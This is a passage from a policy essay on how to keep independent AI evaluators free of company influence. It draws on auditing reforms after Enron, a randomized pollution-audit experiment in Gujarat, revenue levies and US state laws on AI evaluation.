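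The industry is therefore divided, and a legislator who supports inspection can find wealthy allies as well as opponents. But all of this money comes from people with a stake in AI companies. They may disagree strongly about tests for catastrophic risks yet have no view on whether a health regulator should see a chatbot's training data.

Companies have a good case for taking part in policy debates because they know which tests are feasible and how much they cost. Officials who ignore this may write rules that waste money without finding faults. Anthropic defended its donation by saying that companies building AI have a responsibility to help make the technology serve the public. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) argues that governments often lack expertise and react slowly, while companies sometimes regulate themselves well, especially when users can see the improvement. This is plausible for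 a chatbot that gives rude answers, but much less so for a mistake in the training data, which users can't see.

Officials can hear from companies without relying on them alone. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to people who have it, and that these people often work for the companies concerned. A regulator with its own engineers can check what companies tell it. Disclosure of business ties also helps, but it often fails. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that a well-known article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the business ties of five of its 17 authors.

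### How to pay an auditor

Financial auditing has had the same conflict for much longer, because companies pay the accountants who check their accounts. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Listed companies still pay their auditors, but independent directors now choose the firm, which can't sell the same client most kinds of consulting. The firm must change the partner in charge every five years. A new public board inspects the auditors and gets most of its money from a levy on listed companies. In 2024 the board found that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence in 39 per cent of the audits it inspected. It picks many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably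 lower, but the reforms haven't solved the problem.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a more radical change. Factories there had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) arranged for about half of 473 factories to get a randomly assigned auditor, whom a central fund paid a fixed fee. Other inspectors repeated some of these auditors' measurements. The assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely than those at the other factories to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and their factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the central fund contributed by itself.

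Kalkar and colleagues likewise want AI companies to pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. A levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue could help fund this, raising about $46 million a year from Anthropic alone at its revenue rate in the second quarter of 2026. The levy rate would need legal protection, or companies could lobby to cut it after a bad report. If a government assigned the evaluators, it could use that power against a developer it disliked. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this risk realistic. Random assignment from an approved list would reduce it.

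Most American laws have not gone this far. California will approve independent evaluators under a law it passed in September 2026, but the law does not require any company to hire one. Connecticut will choose up to five evaluators for a trial. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. A bill in Congress would require assessments every six months by evaluators that the Commerce Department licenses.

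Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments set the goals and license private regulators, and that AI companies must buy oversight from one of them. Competition would encourage these regulators to develop better tests. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the customers. *Both eyes open* (2023) argues that even a powerful company would struggle to collude with most of the regulators in such a market. But a company that can choose its regulator needs only one of them to be lenient. The government would have to check the regulators' work and withdraw licences, as the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does with auditors.

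Most AI evaluators also lack the agreed standards and the legal right to inspect a company's records that accountants generally have. A levy would not by itself give evaluators access to a developer's training data.
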